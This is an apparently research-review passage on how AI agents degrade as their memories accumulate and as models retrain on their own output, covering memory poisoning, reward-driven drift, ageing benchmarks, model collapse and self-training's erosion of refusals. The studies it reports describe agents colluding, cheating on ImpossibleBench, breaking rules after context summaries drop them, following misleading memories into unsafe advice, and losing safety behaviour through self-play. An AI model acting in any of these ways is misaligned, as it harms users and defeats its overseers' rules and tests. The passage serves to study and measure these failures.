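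These rates combine the effect of reusing a tool with the models' general tendency to write insecure code. Reuse adds a danger of its own, because a fault that was harmless where the agent wrote the tool can do damage somewhere else. One agent made a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer data. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

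Agents can also adopt tools from outside. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the copies. The malicious code comes from outside the agent's own output, but once the agent has saved the tool, it will encounter the code again in later tasks.

The workflow experiment shows that improving an agent's performance can make it less safe, even without any bad experience. An optimisation program called AFlow rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to raise its score on ordinary programming problems. In the winning arrangement, the agent made three attempts at each problem and selected the best. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

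Having three attempts to choose from may help explain the drop in refusals. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the selector takes any attempt that complies, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. That happens with probability 0.363³, or 4.8%, which is close to the measured 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so this can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also saw the selector prefer more detailed answers, and with a harmful request the most detailed answer tends to be the most harmful. This change is easier to forecast than the refund, because anyone who tests the new arrangement with harmful requests will find it.

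### The Alignment Tipping Process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that rewarded experience can push an agent past a threshold, after which it abandons the behaviour it learned in training. They tested this on single agents and on groups.

The single agent solved mathematics problems and could reason directly, at a cost of 0.2 units, or use a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Before each test on hard problems, the agent worked through zero to five easy ones, and the record of its choices and rewards stayed in its context. Han and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two versions trained to use the tool, one from pairs of better and worse responses (DPO) and the other from rewards for correct answers and tool use (GRPO). The last column of the table shows the average reward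 per hard problem that these figures imply if a wrong answer earns nothing.

| Model | Tool use, before and after five easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59%, 47% | 33%, 26% | 1.13, 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45%, 25% | 55%, 50% | 2.31, 2.19 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59%, 29% | 62%, 49% | 2.62, 2.11 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57%, 17% | 59%, 45% | 2.47, 1.97 |

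Declining tool use is a questionable measure of alignment. Avoiding the tool is sensible on an easy problem, where it must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points to justify the extra charge of 0.5 units. On a hard problem, 10 points are enough. The agents carried a good habit from easy problems over to hard ones. Han and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards self-interested strategies, but it reduced the agents' earnings on the hard problems. This looks like the overgeneralisation in *The Memory Trap*, although here it endangered no one.

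The experiment shows that a few easy problems can undo a trained habit. Both trained versions started out more accurate than the original model and ended slightly less accurate. But small differences in the table may be noise, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 157 hard problems, which would give each accuracy figure a standard error of about 4 points.

In the group experiment, eight agents chose at the same time whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, it shrank by 20%. An agent that stayed out kept what it had. An agent can therefore expect to gain from colluding when it thinks success is more likely than not, and seeing one success or failure can change that belief. After each of three rounds, every agent saw what all the others had done.

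The outcome depended on how many agents had to collude for collusion to succeed. Early successes led more agents to join when two or four were enough, but when six or eight were needed, early failures made agents less likely to collude, and collusion often fell to almost nothing. In one run that required four colluders, the number rose from five to seven to all eight, even though the agents were copies of a model trained with GRPO not to collude.

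At that threshold, training had reduced initial collusion from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. If eight agents each collude independently with probability 0.357, at least four do so about 31% of the time. At 0.571, the figure is 78%. Chance in the first round could therefore lead identical groups to opposite outcomes, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. The evidence is thin, because the percentages are consistent with just 56 decisions, or one group of eight in each of seven games. The word "collusion" may also make the behaviour sound worse than it was, since the agents in the run that Han and colleagues describe were deciding whether to share information.

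In a second group experiment, agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. A proposal counted as a violation if it didn't move the number in the agent's assigned direction. Violations were most common when one side had a single member. They increased over time for the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1 mini but remained low for the DPO-trained version, which contradicts the broader claim that such training offers little protection. Some violations may have been ordinary compromise, since leaving the number unchanged also counted.

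### Memories from outside and biased feedback

The experiments so far don't show how much harm comes from writing bad memories and how much from trusting them. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) isolates the harm from trusting them by supplying the memories. In 108 of its cases, a user asks for advice, for example about health or money, and in the other 83, the agent carries out a task with tools. Each memory store mixes correct entries with misleading ones, most of which leave out a caveat. A case has three related queries, and the agent's reply to each goes into the store before the next. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers.

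In the advice cases, nine models gave unsafe replies to 76% of first queries on average. By the third query, the average was 75% without feedback and 86% with it. GPT-5, the safest model at the start, rose from 49% to 59% without feedback and to 78% with it. These figures count replies that merely failed to warn the user as unsafe, so they are not rates of active harm. The queries are the same with and without feedback, so the comparison is still informative.

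Comparisons between rounds are less reliable because the later queries seem to have been harder. Without memory, for example, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe replies to 50.5% of first queries and 66.7% of third queries. With the misleading memories, its rates were 85.2% and 89.8%. In the tasks with tools, memory made almost no difference to this model, which failed on 89.2% of third queries with or without it. Xie and colleagues have good evidence that misleading memories make advice less safe and that biased feedback worsens the effect, but their results for tool tasks mostly reflect weaknesses the models already had.

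### Partial remedies and models that resist

Several simple measures reduce the harm. The table lists those with before-and-after figures.

| Study | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Prompt to treat memories as references only | Refusals of harmful code requests: 54.4% to 66.9% |
| Shao and colleagues | The same prompt | Choosing what had earned good ratings over users' interests: 71.8% to 51.4% |
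| Shao and colleagues | Prompt to assess outside software first | Refusals of malicious projects, Qwen3-235B: 7.3% to 69.0% |
| Shao and colleagues | Safety prompt for the step that selects an answer | Successful attacks: 83.1% to 77.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | Safety prompt | Unsafe advice, first query: 76% to 56% |
| Xie and colleagues | Tools for correcting memories and searching the web | Unsafe advice, first query: 76% to 38% |

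None of the fixes tested in Shao and colleagues' experiments restored the behaviour of an agent without memory. The correction tools also became less effective under biased feedback, and the rate of unsafe advice was back at 50% by the third query. In the advice cases, those tools came with web access, so part of the improvement may be due to better information rather than cleaner memory.

Deleting stored solutions can help or hurt an agent, depending on how well the judge evaluates their results. Xiong and colleagues deleted solutions that had repeatedly led to poor results. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when the judge had the correct answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when the judge was another language model, because it discarded useful examples.

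A more radical option is to stop storing rules. Wang and colleagues built an agent that keeps records of what happened, works out advice from them for each new task, and then discards the advice. In a simulated household, an agent based on Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of tasks when it discarded the advice, compared with 26.7% when it kept the advice for reuse. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, discarding the advice raised completion only from 92.7% to 96.0%. Old errors can still carry over through the records, and Wang and colleagues measured task success, not safety. Their approach would also have only a limited effect on the memory trap, since raw transcripts caused unsafe actions too. Liang and colleagues suggest recording the occasion for which each permission was given, and asking the user before an agent relies on a remembered preference to do something irreversible, but they haven't tested either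 idea.

Newer models were less affected by their notes in some tests, but not all. Opus 4.8 was much less likely than Opus 4.7 to turn permission for a chore into an unsafe action, and Sonnet 5 was less likely to do so than Sonnet 4.6. On ImpossibleBench, however, cheating increased more in the newer model of each pair. Fable 5 came closest to general resistance, with rates of 5% for both unsafe actions and hidden faults, though a safety filter ended 39% of the hidden-fault sessions early, and the rate was 8.7% when those were excluded. A note from a user who wanted strict feedback still led Fable 5 to reject more than half of the sound arguments it read, so a developer who had tested it only for unsafe actions would have wrongly concluded that its notes hardly affected it.

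## How does reliability change as memory accumulates?

An agent can become less useful over months even if its notes never lead it to act unsafely. It may forget what a user told it, mix up two people's details, or rely on a fact that has changed. If such declines are gradual, a developer can measure the first few sessions and extrapolate, but early results give little warning of sudden declines.

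AgingBench, a benchmark from the University of Texas at Austin, measures these declines. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) used it to test ten memory systems with six models in six scenarios, such as a lifestyle assistant and a software project. They did more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each.

In the main experiments, a program generates a history of 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens, and the agent receives it one session at a time. The user states a set of facts in the first eight sessions. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers the same questions about those facts from memory, and a program checks the answers. The agent's ageing curve plots its accuracy against the number of sessions.

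### Four kinds of ageing

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four ageing mechanisms. In compression ageing, the agent loses a detail when it writes or rewrites its memory, such as a cosmetics brand that the user mentioned only once. In interference ageing, the detail is still in the store, but the agent confuses it with similar ones. For example, a user gives a library membership number and later mentions an uncle's and a cousin's, and the agent answers with one of theirs. In revision ageing, the agent gives an outdated version of a fact that has changed, as when a user keeps changing coworking spaces and the agent names an old one. Maintenance ageing follows an operation on the agent, as when a developer replaces the model that writes the memory and the new model discards facts that the old one had kept.

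The table shows the first three effects at session 50 for six of the memory systems. Each cell gives the GPT-6 Luna result first, then the Claude Haiku 5.5 result.

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed details answered with a wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0%, 0% | 37, 29 points | 54%, 56% |
| MemoryOS (topic summaries and a user profile) | 0%, 0% | 22, 22 points | 85%, 81% |
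| SimpleMem (extracted facts) | 0%, 0% | 11, 4 points | 9%, 6% |
| Notebook that the model edits itself | 9%, 1% | 3, 3 points | 6%, 4% |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 56%, 60% | 21, 24 points | 13%, 35% |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 97%, 88% | 17, 23 points | 4%, 13% |

Systems that keep everything tend to return outdated values, while systems that rewrite a short summary lose facts that never changed. No system is best against all four mechanisms, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, but SimpleMem and the notebook came close with Haiku 5.5. Serious decline over 50 sessions is therefore not inevitable.

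Reliability in ordinary use is probably lower than these results suggest. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced direct questions with tasks that depended on a remembered detail, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist". Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority included a request for the missing detail.

### Locating the fault

To find out why an agent fails, Zhu and colleagues replace parts of its memory with a perfect substitute, or oracle. Let A₁ be the agent's ordinary accuracy. A₂ is its accuracy when every search returns all the relevant entries in its own store, and A₃ is its accuracy when it receives the relevant passages of the original conversations instead. Both substitutes also supply the competing values, without marking which is correct. The errors are then

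- A₂ − A₁ in retrieval,
- A₃ − A₂ in writing,
- 1 − A₃ in use,

and they add up to 1 − A₁, the total error rate.

In one case, a user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank, and another app, belonging to someone called Alex, worked with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's bank, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. These six needed different fixes. Three answered correctly once a search returned all the relevant entries, but the other three needed the original passages because their stores no longer connected the user's app with ZephyrBank.

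When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna clean evidence at session 50, it made errors in using it on at most 3% of questions in each of the six systems for which they report the figure. When they mixed the same evidence into what the agent had actually retrieved or stored, the error rate rose to between 8% and 20% for every system except search over the raw history.

A better model helps only with the stages that it carries out. With search over the raw history, accuracy on facts at session 50 was 58% with the older GPT-4o mini and 62% with GPT-6 Luna. With the notebook, which the model writes itself, accuracy was 19% with GPT-4o mini and 87% with GPT-6 Luna. A developer therefore cannot apply an ageing curve from one combination of model and memory to another.

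### Gradual declines and jumps

Zhu and colleagues did not test whether early checkpoints predict later ones, so the case for extrapolating rests on how each mechanism works. Interference seems the most suitable for this. Similar facts keep arriving, and each makes it slightly less likely that a search returns the right one, so average accuracy should fall gradually. With search over the raw history, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell from 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50. But the size of the fall varied between histories, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so a good forecast of the average could be quite inaccurate for a particular user.

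Other declines begin only at a threshold. Each search of the raw history returns ten passages. Suppose a detail has had V versions, with V above ten, and the search returns ten of them at random. The latest is among them with probability 10/V. To name the version before it, the agent needs to see both of the last two, which happens with probability (10/V) × 9/(V − 1). This rough calculation comes close to GPT-6 Luna's accuracy after 200 sessions:

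| Versions | Latest version: calculated, measured | Previous version: calculated, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100%, 97% | 100%, 93% |
| 10 | 100%, 96% | 100%, 82% |
| 20 | 50%, 53% | 24%, 21% |
| 30 | 33%, 32% | 10%, 8% |

The close match may be partly luck, since the agent could search up to five times and other passages compete for the ten places. Still, someone who knew the search limit could have predicted the fall in accuracy. A tester who asked only for the latest version and stopped at ten versions would have seen almost perfect accuracy and no sign of the fall. Even with the whole history in context, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy when asked how many versions there had been was 92% with six versions and 6% with 30.

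Even when average reliability declines smoothly, an individual memory can lose a fact all at once. In one case, a user said in session 4 that they were loyal to the brand VelvetEssence. The agent, which rewrote its summary after every session, answered correctly about the brand at every checkpoint up to session 30. Meanwhile, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%. The summary then exceeded its word limit, the software cut off the end, and the fact was gone by session 35. A tester could have predicted the loss by tracking the line's position, but not from the agent's answers alone.

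In another case, an agent based on GPT-4o mini lost most of its notes without such a warning. Its notebook had 71 notes at session 20. After session 24, the agent deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five.

Replacing the underlying model can also change reliability abruptly. Zhu and colleagues switched the model that wrote the memory at session 30, kept the model that answered questions the same, and compared the result with a run without the switch. When the memory consisted of a summary and the latest session, and the newer Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5, the share of early facts still in memory at session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than without the switch. In stores that kept raw or extracted records, the switch changed that share by at most 3 points.

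An upgrade can make an agent forget, and the old ageing curve cannot show this in advance, so the new model has to be tested. When each model was used from the start with the same kind of memory, Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts and Haiku 4.5 lost 30%, which correctly indicated that forgetting would increase after the upgrade.

### Rules lost in summaries

An agent can also lose its instructions through compaction. When a long task fills the context window, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, then replaces the original with the summary.

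*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in 1,323 episodes. In a typical episode, the agent learns that it must not email anyone outside the company, works for a while, and then receives a request to email an outside lawyer. With the rule still in context, no model broke it. After the context was summarised once, the models broke their rules in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When given no rule, the models took the prohibited action in 47% of episodes, so on average a summarised rule still had some effect.

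The omission of a rule from the summary explains violations better than the length of the conversation does. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in long conversations that weren't summarised. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when Chen gave it a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back. The model that writes the summary matters more than the one that acts on it. In tests of five rules specific to an organisation, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's.

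After summarising, violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions such as deleting a production database, which models often refuse to do anyway. As the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The headline rate of 30% therefore applies to the very short summaries Chen used. Reinserting the rule after each summary, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero.

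Long tasks involve many summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Because each summary draws on the one before, an agent can rarely recover a rule once a summary omits it.

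The loss from the first summary overpredicts later losses. If every summary lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first did, fewer than 0.1 of the three rules would survive ten summaries, but about 1.07 did. One reason is that models differ in how many rules their summaries keep. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The later points on the curve also come only from runs that needed many summaries, so they may represent a different mix of models.

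The loss of rules did not show up in task scores, which barely changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when Salle and colleagues triggered summaries earlier and so more often. The agents could reread their files to see what they had built, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Summaries of 44 real coding sessions also omitted more rules than tasks: they left out 6% of users' requests for features, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A developer who monitors only whether the work gets done could therefore miss the loss. These experiments do not show that lost rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

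### Memory that is worse than none

When facts change, an agent that keeps every record can do worse than one with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that learns which tool works for each kind of job, then changed which tool was right without telling it. After the change, an agent with no memory succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 21.0% for one that kept every record.

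A memory that replaced old records with new successes also scored 21.0%. The old record led the agent to choose the wrong tool, so the attempt failed and produced no new success to replace the record. This feedback loop keeps an agent failing after the world has changed. TEPA, the researchers' own system, stops using a record once enough new evidence contradicts it, and it succeeded 95.0% of the time.

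Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when memory does harm. Let s be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated record, f the chance that it then follows the record, and b the benefit of whatever in memory is still correct. Memory is worse than none when

s × f > b.

A test before any facts have changed measures b while s is still zero, so it shows only the benefit.

The agents in these simulations were scripted programs, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not failure rates for language models. In a separate test, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 58.3% of questions about changed facts correctly when its memory kept every version of each fact, and 89.0% when newer facts replaced older ones. Outdated records hurt the model's accuracy, but the test did not include a version without memory, so it does not show that the model would have done better with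 none.

### Learning from experience

Memory often improves agents' average performance. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) gives agents sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. It needs fewer queries as it learns about the tables, but a reorganisation halfway through makes some of that knowledge wrong.

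To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system with and without its accumulated experience. The normalised gain is

(r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without),

where r is the average reward and r_max the highest possible. An agent that scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

The highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all its previous work left in context. This plain approach did not always beat dedicated memory systems, though Asawa and colleagues report that it did. With GPT-5.4, plain context gave a 20.1% gain, about the same as a memory system called Mem0 (20.2%) and more than one called ACE (8.6%) or a notepad (7.8%). With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain context. Plain context also has a limit, because an agent in use for months will eventually fill its context window.

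Asawa and colleagues write that accumulated state frequently hurts, yet all twelve combinations of system and model had a positive average gain. The leading system's sales forecasts improved by the third problem but then levelled off, and experience made little difference to its results in poker, programming and the analysis of medical studies. With plain context, GPT-5.4 lost almost all its advantage each time the conditions of a task changed. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep improving.

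Research agents show a similar limit. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five agents that keep their state between tasks with the same agents reset before each task. All five made faster progress on average without resets, mainly because they found a first working solution sooner, but their final results were not consistently better. After adjusting for the number of attempts, the time to the first solution and its quality, the comparison showed no remaining advantage for any agent, so experience gave them a better start but did not make their later search more effective.

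Whether a reset helps may depend on what an agent has accumulated. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents explore and check less as they work through long data analyses, which can leave early mistakes undetected. Resetting the code environment partway through raised accuracy on tasks where the agent scored badly without a reset and lowered it on tasks where the agent scored well. Part of this pattern could be chance, because the benchmark groups tasks by their no-reset accuracy on the same turns it then compares. A task that scored badly through bad luck would tend to score better on any second run. Grouping tasks by their accuracy in a separate run would remove this problem.

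*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a test to measure the effect of clearing only an agent's memory. The test compares two copies of the agent, one of which loses its notes and skills after every task. Both copies keep working in the environment they have changed, so a difference between them can come from the environment as well as from memory.

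## What happens when a model is trained on data it generated?

When a model is trained on its own output, the effects of that output build up in its weights. Deleting the agent's notes doesn't remove those effects.

### One generation of the loop

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studies a simple version of this loop with small language models. The current model continues 4,200 short prompts from Wikipedia text. A filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on them to become the next generation. Only text passes from one generation to the next. Other loops continue training from the latest weights, so earlier generations also affect later ones through the weights.

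The filter can also be a score. Absolute-Zero, the system that invents its own coding problems, runs the code to check its answers. Cursor scores Composer's work by how users respond, which brings in information from outside the model.

Loops also differ in which data each generation trains on. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the newest samples. Under accumulation, it trains on the new samples and all earlier data, including the original human data. Under mixing, it receives some fresh data from outside the loop. For example, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, which adds a little human guidance to self-play to limit drift and loss of diversity.

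*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) summarizes two studies from 2024. Shumailov and colleagues showed that when generated data replaces earlier training data, a model's output can lose variety and drift away from the original data, which researchers call model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed that accumulating data, or regularly adding new real data, can prevent it.

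### Retraining as a random walk

Suppose the "model" is just an estimate of the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The first generation averages n real observations. Each later generation draws n samples from a normal distribution centred on the previous estimate and averages those. Every average adds a random error with variance 1/n, and nothing pulls the estimate back, so after T generations its variance is

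T/n.

Xu and colleagues therefore describe recursive training as a random walk whose step size depends on the number of samples. The same reasoning applies to other ways of handling the data. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate around the true mean for each, starting from 100 real observations.

| Training data | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new samples replace the old | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
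| 100 new samples join the old | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 50 new samples and 50 new real observations | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| New samples replace the old, twice as many each time | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Doubling the sample each generation works but would require more than 10³¹ samples by the hundredth generation. Xu and colleagues prove that the sample can grow more slowly, as long as it grows faster than linearly with the generation number. If the estimates are also substantially biased, it has to grow faster still.

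Accumulation and mixing do equally well in the table, but they differ in how long early errors last. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the estimate settles, but early errors stay in it permanently, much as early draws do in the Pólya urn. With mixing, the real observations correct half of any remaining error in each generation.

The average over many runs can also differ greatly from the result of a typical run. Suppose the mean is known and each generation estimates the variance from ten samples. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over all runs stays at the true value. But in a typical run the estimate shrinks by about 10% per generation, and after 50 generations the median is only about 0.6% of the true variance. A few runs with enormous variances keep the average up. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the mean squared error after 50 generations is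 about 9,100 times the square of the true variance.

A forecast that quality will fall on average therefore leaves open which of many possible models a particular run will become.

### With and without an outside source

*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that the long-run result depends on whether training continues to include any fresh data, even a small amount. In Borkar's setup, each training sample comes from an outside source with probability a and from the current model with probability 1 − a.

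If a is zero, the model's expected output in the next generation equals its current output, which makes the process a martingale. Borkar proves that the model eventually produces the same output every time, and that which output it settles on is random. If a is above zero, the long-run average equals the outside source, but individual generations are noisier than independent samples from that source.

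Repeated coin tosses illustrate both cases. The model is the probability p of heads, starting at 0.5. Each generation consists of ten tosses, and the share of heads becomes the new p. If all ten tosses come up the same, p becomes 0 or 1 and stays there. The chance that two tosses from the current model differ starts at 50% and falls by a tenth per generation on average, to 17% after ten generations and 0.3% after 50. Every run eventually collapses to only heads or only tails. The two outcomes are equally likely, so nobody can predict which one a run will reach.

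Now some of the tosses come from a separate coin that is always fair. The table gives the long-run standard deviation of p between runs, calculated from Borkar's scheme.

| Share of outside tosses | 10 tosses per generation | 1,000 tosses per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.16 | 0.02 |

With ten tosses and a 1% outside source, the average of p over all runs is 0.5, but at any moment most runs are close to 0 or 1. No run stays there permanently, because the outside source halves the expected gap from 0.5 about every 69 generations. A 10% source halves it in fewer than seven. A small outside source therefore guarantees an average near 0.5 in the long run, but a developer with one model may need a much larger source, or many more samples, to keep that model close to 0.5.

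Sampling error alone reduces diversity slowly at realistic sample sizes. With 2,100 samples per generation, the coin would take about 1,455 generations to lose half its diversity. Rare outputs disappear much sooner. A phrase that the model uses once in 2,100 texts has a 37% chance of being absent from the next training set. Yet some experiments with language models have reported repeated phrases within ten generations, which needs another explanation.

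### Reused random numbers

Liu and Han found one in the software that uses random numbers to pick each token. Programmers often fix the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers, so they can repeat an experiment exactly. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting one seed for a batch gives every request in the batch the same random numbers at each step.

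Liu and Han tested four ways of setting seeds on two StableLM models. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that are unique. This share was at least 98% at the start.

| Random numbers shared across the batch | Reused in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B, generation 3 | StableLM-3B, generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Yes | No | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% | 99.9% |
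| No | No | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Diversity collapsed only when the random numbers were both shared and reused. Each token receives a random draw x, and a low draw favours it. If a token has probability p in every request, it wins in a share

exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

of them. Averaged over all possible draws, this share is exactly p, so a single reply gives no sign of a problem. But suppose that a token with a 5% probability gets a draw of 0.05. It then wins in 39% of the requests. If retraining raises its probability to 39% and the same draw returns, it wins in 92%, and a generation later in nearly all. With a draw of 0.2, the same token falls to 2% and then almost to zero. The dividing line is a draw of about 0.16. This simplified model has two attractors, and one random number decides which of them the token approaches. If the draws change in every generation, their effects average out to zero.

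A string of capitalised words that appeared in none of the prompts took over StableLM-2-1.6B's output. It appeared in only two of the first generation's continuations, about 75 words in. Three generations later, it was in every text that Liu and Han sampled. They could trace the phrase back to the random numbers afterwards, but their simplified model doesn't predict which of several favoured phrases will take over.

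Giving each request its own seed at that point did not undo the change. Diversity rose to 82%, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts, while it appeared in none of the texts from a model that had never trained on reused random numbers. This resembles hysteresis, but Liu and Han tested only one model at one generation, so further training with independent random numbers might still remove the phrase.

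The same mistake may have affected published results. Liu and Han examined the data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse in Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each, close to the 64 copies that the study's sampling script would produce. They don't establish how much of the study's reported behaviour the duplication explains.

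With independent seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. By then, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B contained long runs of symbols, yet its diversity score stayed near 100% because the nonsensical texts differed from one another. A developer who monitored only diversity would have missed the incoherence.

These models have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and Liu and Han ran most settings only once. The effect also disappeared when they lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7. Still, the experiment shows that a setting can determine what a self-trained model becomes even when no test of a single reply could detect that setting.

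### When separate runs take the same route

When each request has its own seed, different runs can end up much alike. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight small models write into a shared pool of 2,100 texts. Each model then trained on the pool, starting from its original weights, and the cycle repeated for five generations. Liu and Han represented each model's writing by an average vector and measured how far that vector moved.

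When all eight models contributed equally, they moved an average of 83 units, while two runs with entirely different seeds ended only 0.79 units apart. These are cosine distances, which grow with the square of ordinary distance, so the gap between the runs was about a tenth of the distance travelled, not a hundredth. One run could therefore still predict the average style of the other. The two runs could still differ in rare behaviour, such as how they answer one unusual request, which would barely affect an average over 800 texts per model.

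The models' use of common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 per thousand words to 78. The sampling settings caused this drop by penalising words that a text had already used. Without the penalties, the models started at 302 function words per thousand, and the rate rose over the next four generations. Someone who knew the settings could have predicted the direction of the drift, but the random-walk model could not, because it assumes that each generation samples faithfully from the last.

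Changing each model's share of the pool mostly affected how fast the group drifted. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the group after five generations was about two and a half generations behind where it had been with equal shares, and the other models came no closer to Phi-2's style. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half, the group did not slow down. So a forecaster who knew only a supplier's market share could not predict how fast the models that learn from its output will drift.

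Human text also slowed the drift. Compared with a pool half written by Phi-2, replacing a quarter of the whole pool with human text reduced the distance the models drifted by 20%, and replacing half reduced it by 42%. They still drifted along the same path. Borkar's theorem guarantees that the average returns to the outside source only when the loop has no bias of its own, and here the penalties biased every generation in the same direction.

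### What self-training does to safety

Training a model on its own successes can also weaken behaviour that the training doesn't target. Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero on two models with 7 billion weights each for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they gave the models harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and measured the share of safe replies. The share trended clearly downward in both. By contrast, the customer-service agent that learned from its memory was stable for 50 rounds and then changed abruptly.

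The decline through training may be more gradual because each update averages over many examples, while a single note can affect everything an agent does next. But the evidence for this contrast is limited, because Shao and colleagues fitted smoothed curves to their measurements, which can hide a jump, and the memory experiment was a single run.

The training data and the usual performance tests would not have revealed the decline in safety. The problems and solutions were ordinary coding tasks with no harmful content, and Absolute-Zero training raised the coding version of the 7-billion-weight model from 54.0% to 72.6% on a mathematics benchmark. After this self-play, 63.5% of the model's replies were safe. Safety also declined without reinforcement learning. When Shao and colleagues instead trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions that self-play had produced, the share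 of safe replies was even lower, at 52.25%.

After self-training, SEAgent, the computer-use agent that practises on its own failures, also carried out the kinds of harmful instructions it had previously declined and no longer avoided phishing sites, although its success rate on tasks in one code editor had risen from 13.0% to 40.5%.

Shao and colleagues tried to restore one model's safety after Absolute-Zero training by training it further on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its share of safe replies rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. On HarmBench's 400 requests, that gain would be 13 more safe replies, few enough that chance could explain much of it.

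Liu, Fu and Ho found the same decline in a larger test, reported in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026). They trained small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models for 500 steps with two methods, Absolute-Zero and EVOL-RL, which rewards reasoning on problems that the model generates. Before training, the models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. Their refusal rate fell by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at around 70% to 75%.

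The similar curves suggest that a developer could learn a lot from a trial run of the same training. But a straight-line extrapolation from the first 200 steps would have overestimated the loss by step 500 at 38 to 50 points, when the models trained with EVOL-RL lost 23 to 29. Liu and colleagues warn that longer training would probably reduce refusals further, although their own curves had levelled off.

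### Safe answers that train a model to be unsafe

Even a model's own refusals can be dangerous training data. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt and an extra cue. The student receives only the prompt and is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities. The updated student then becomes the next teacher.

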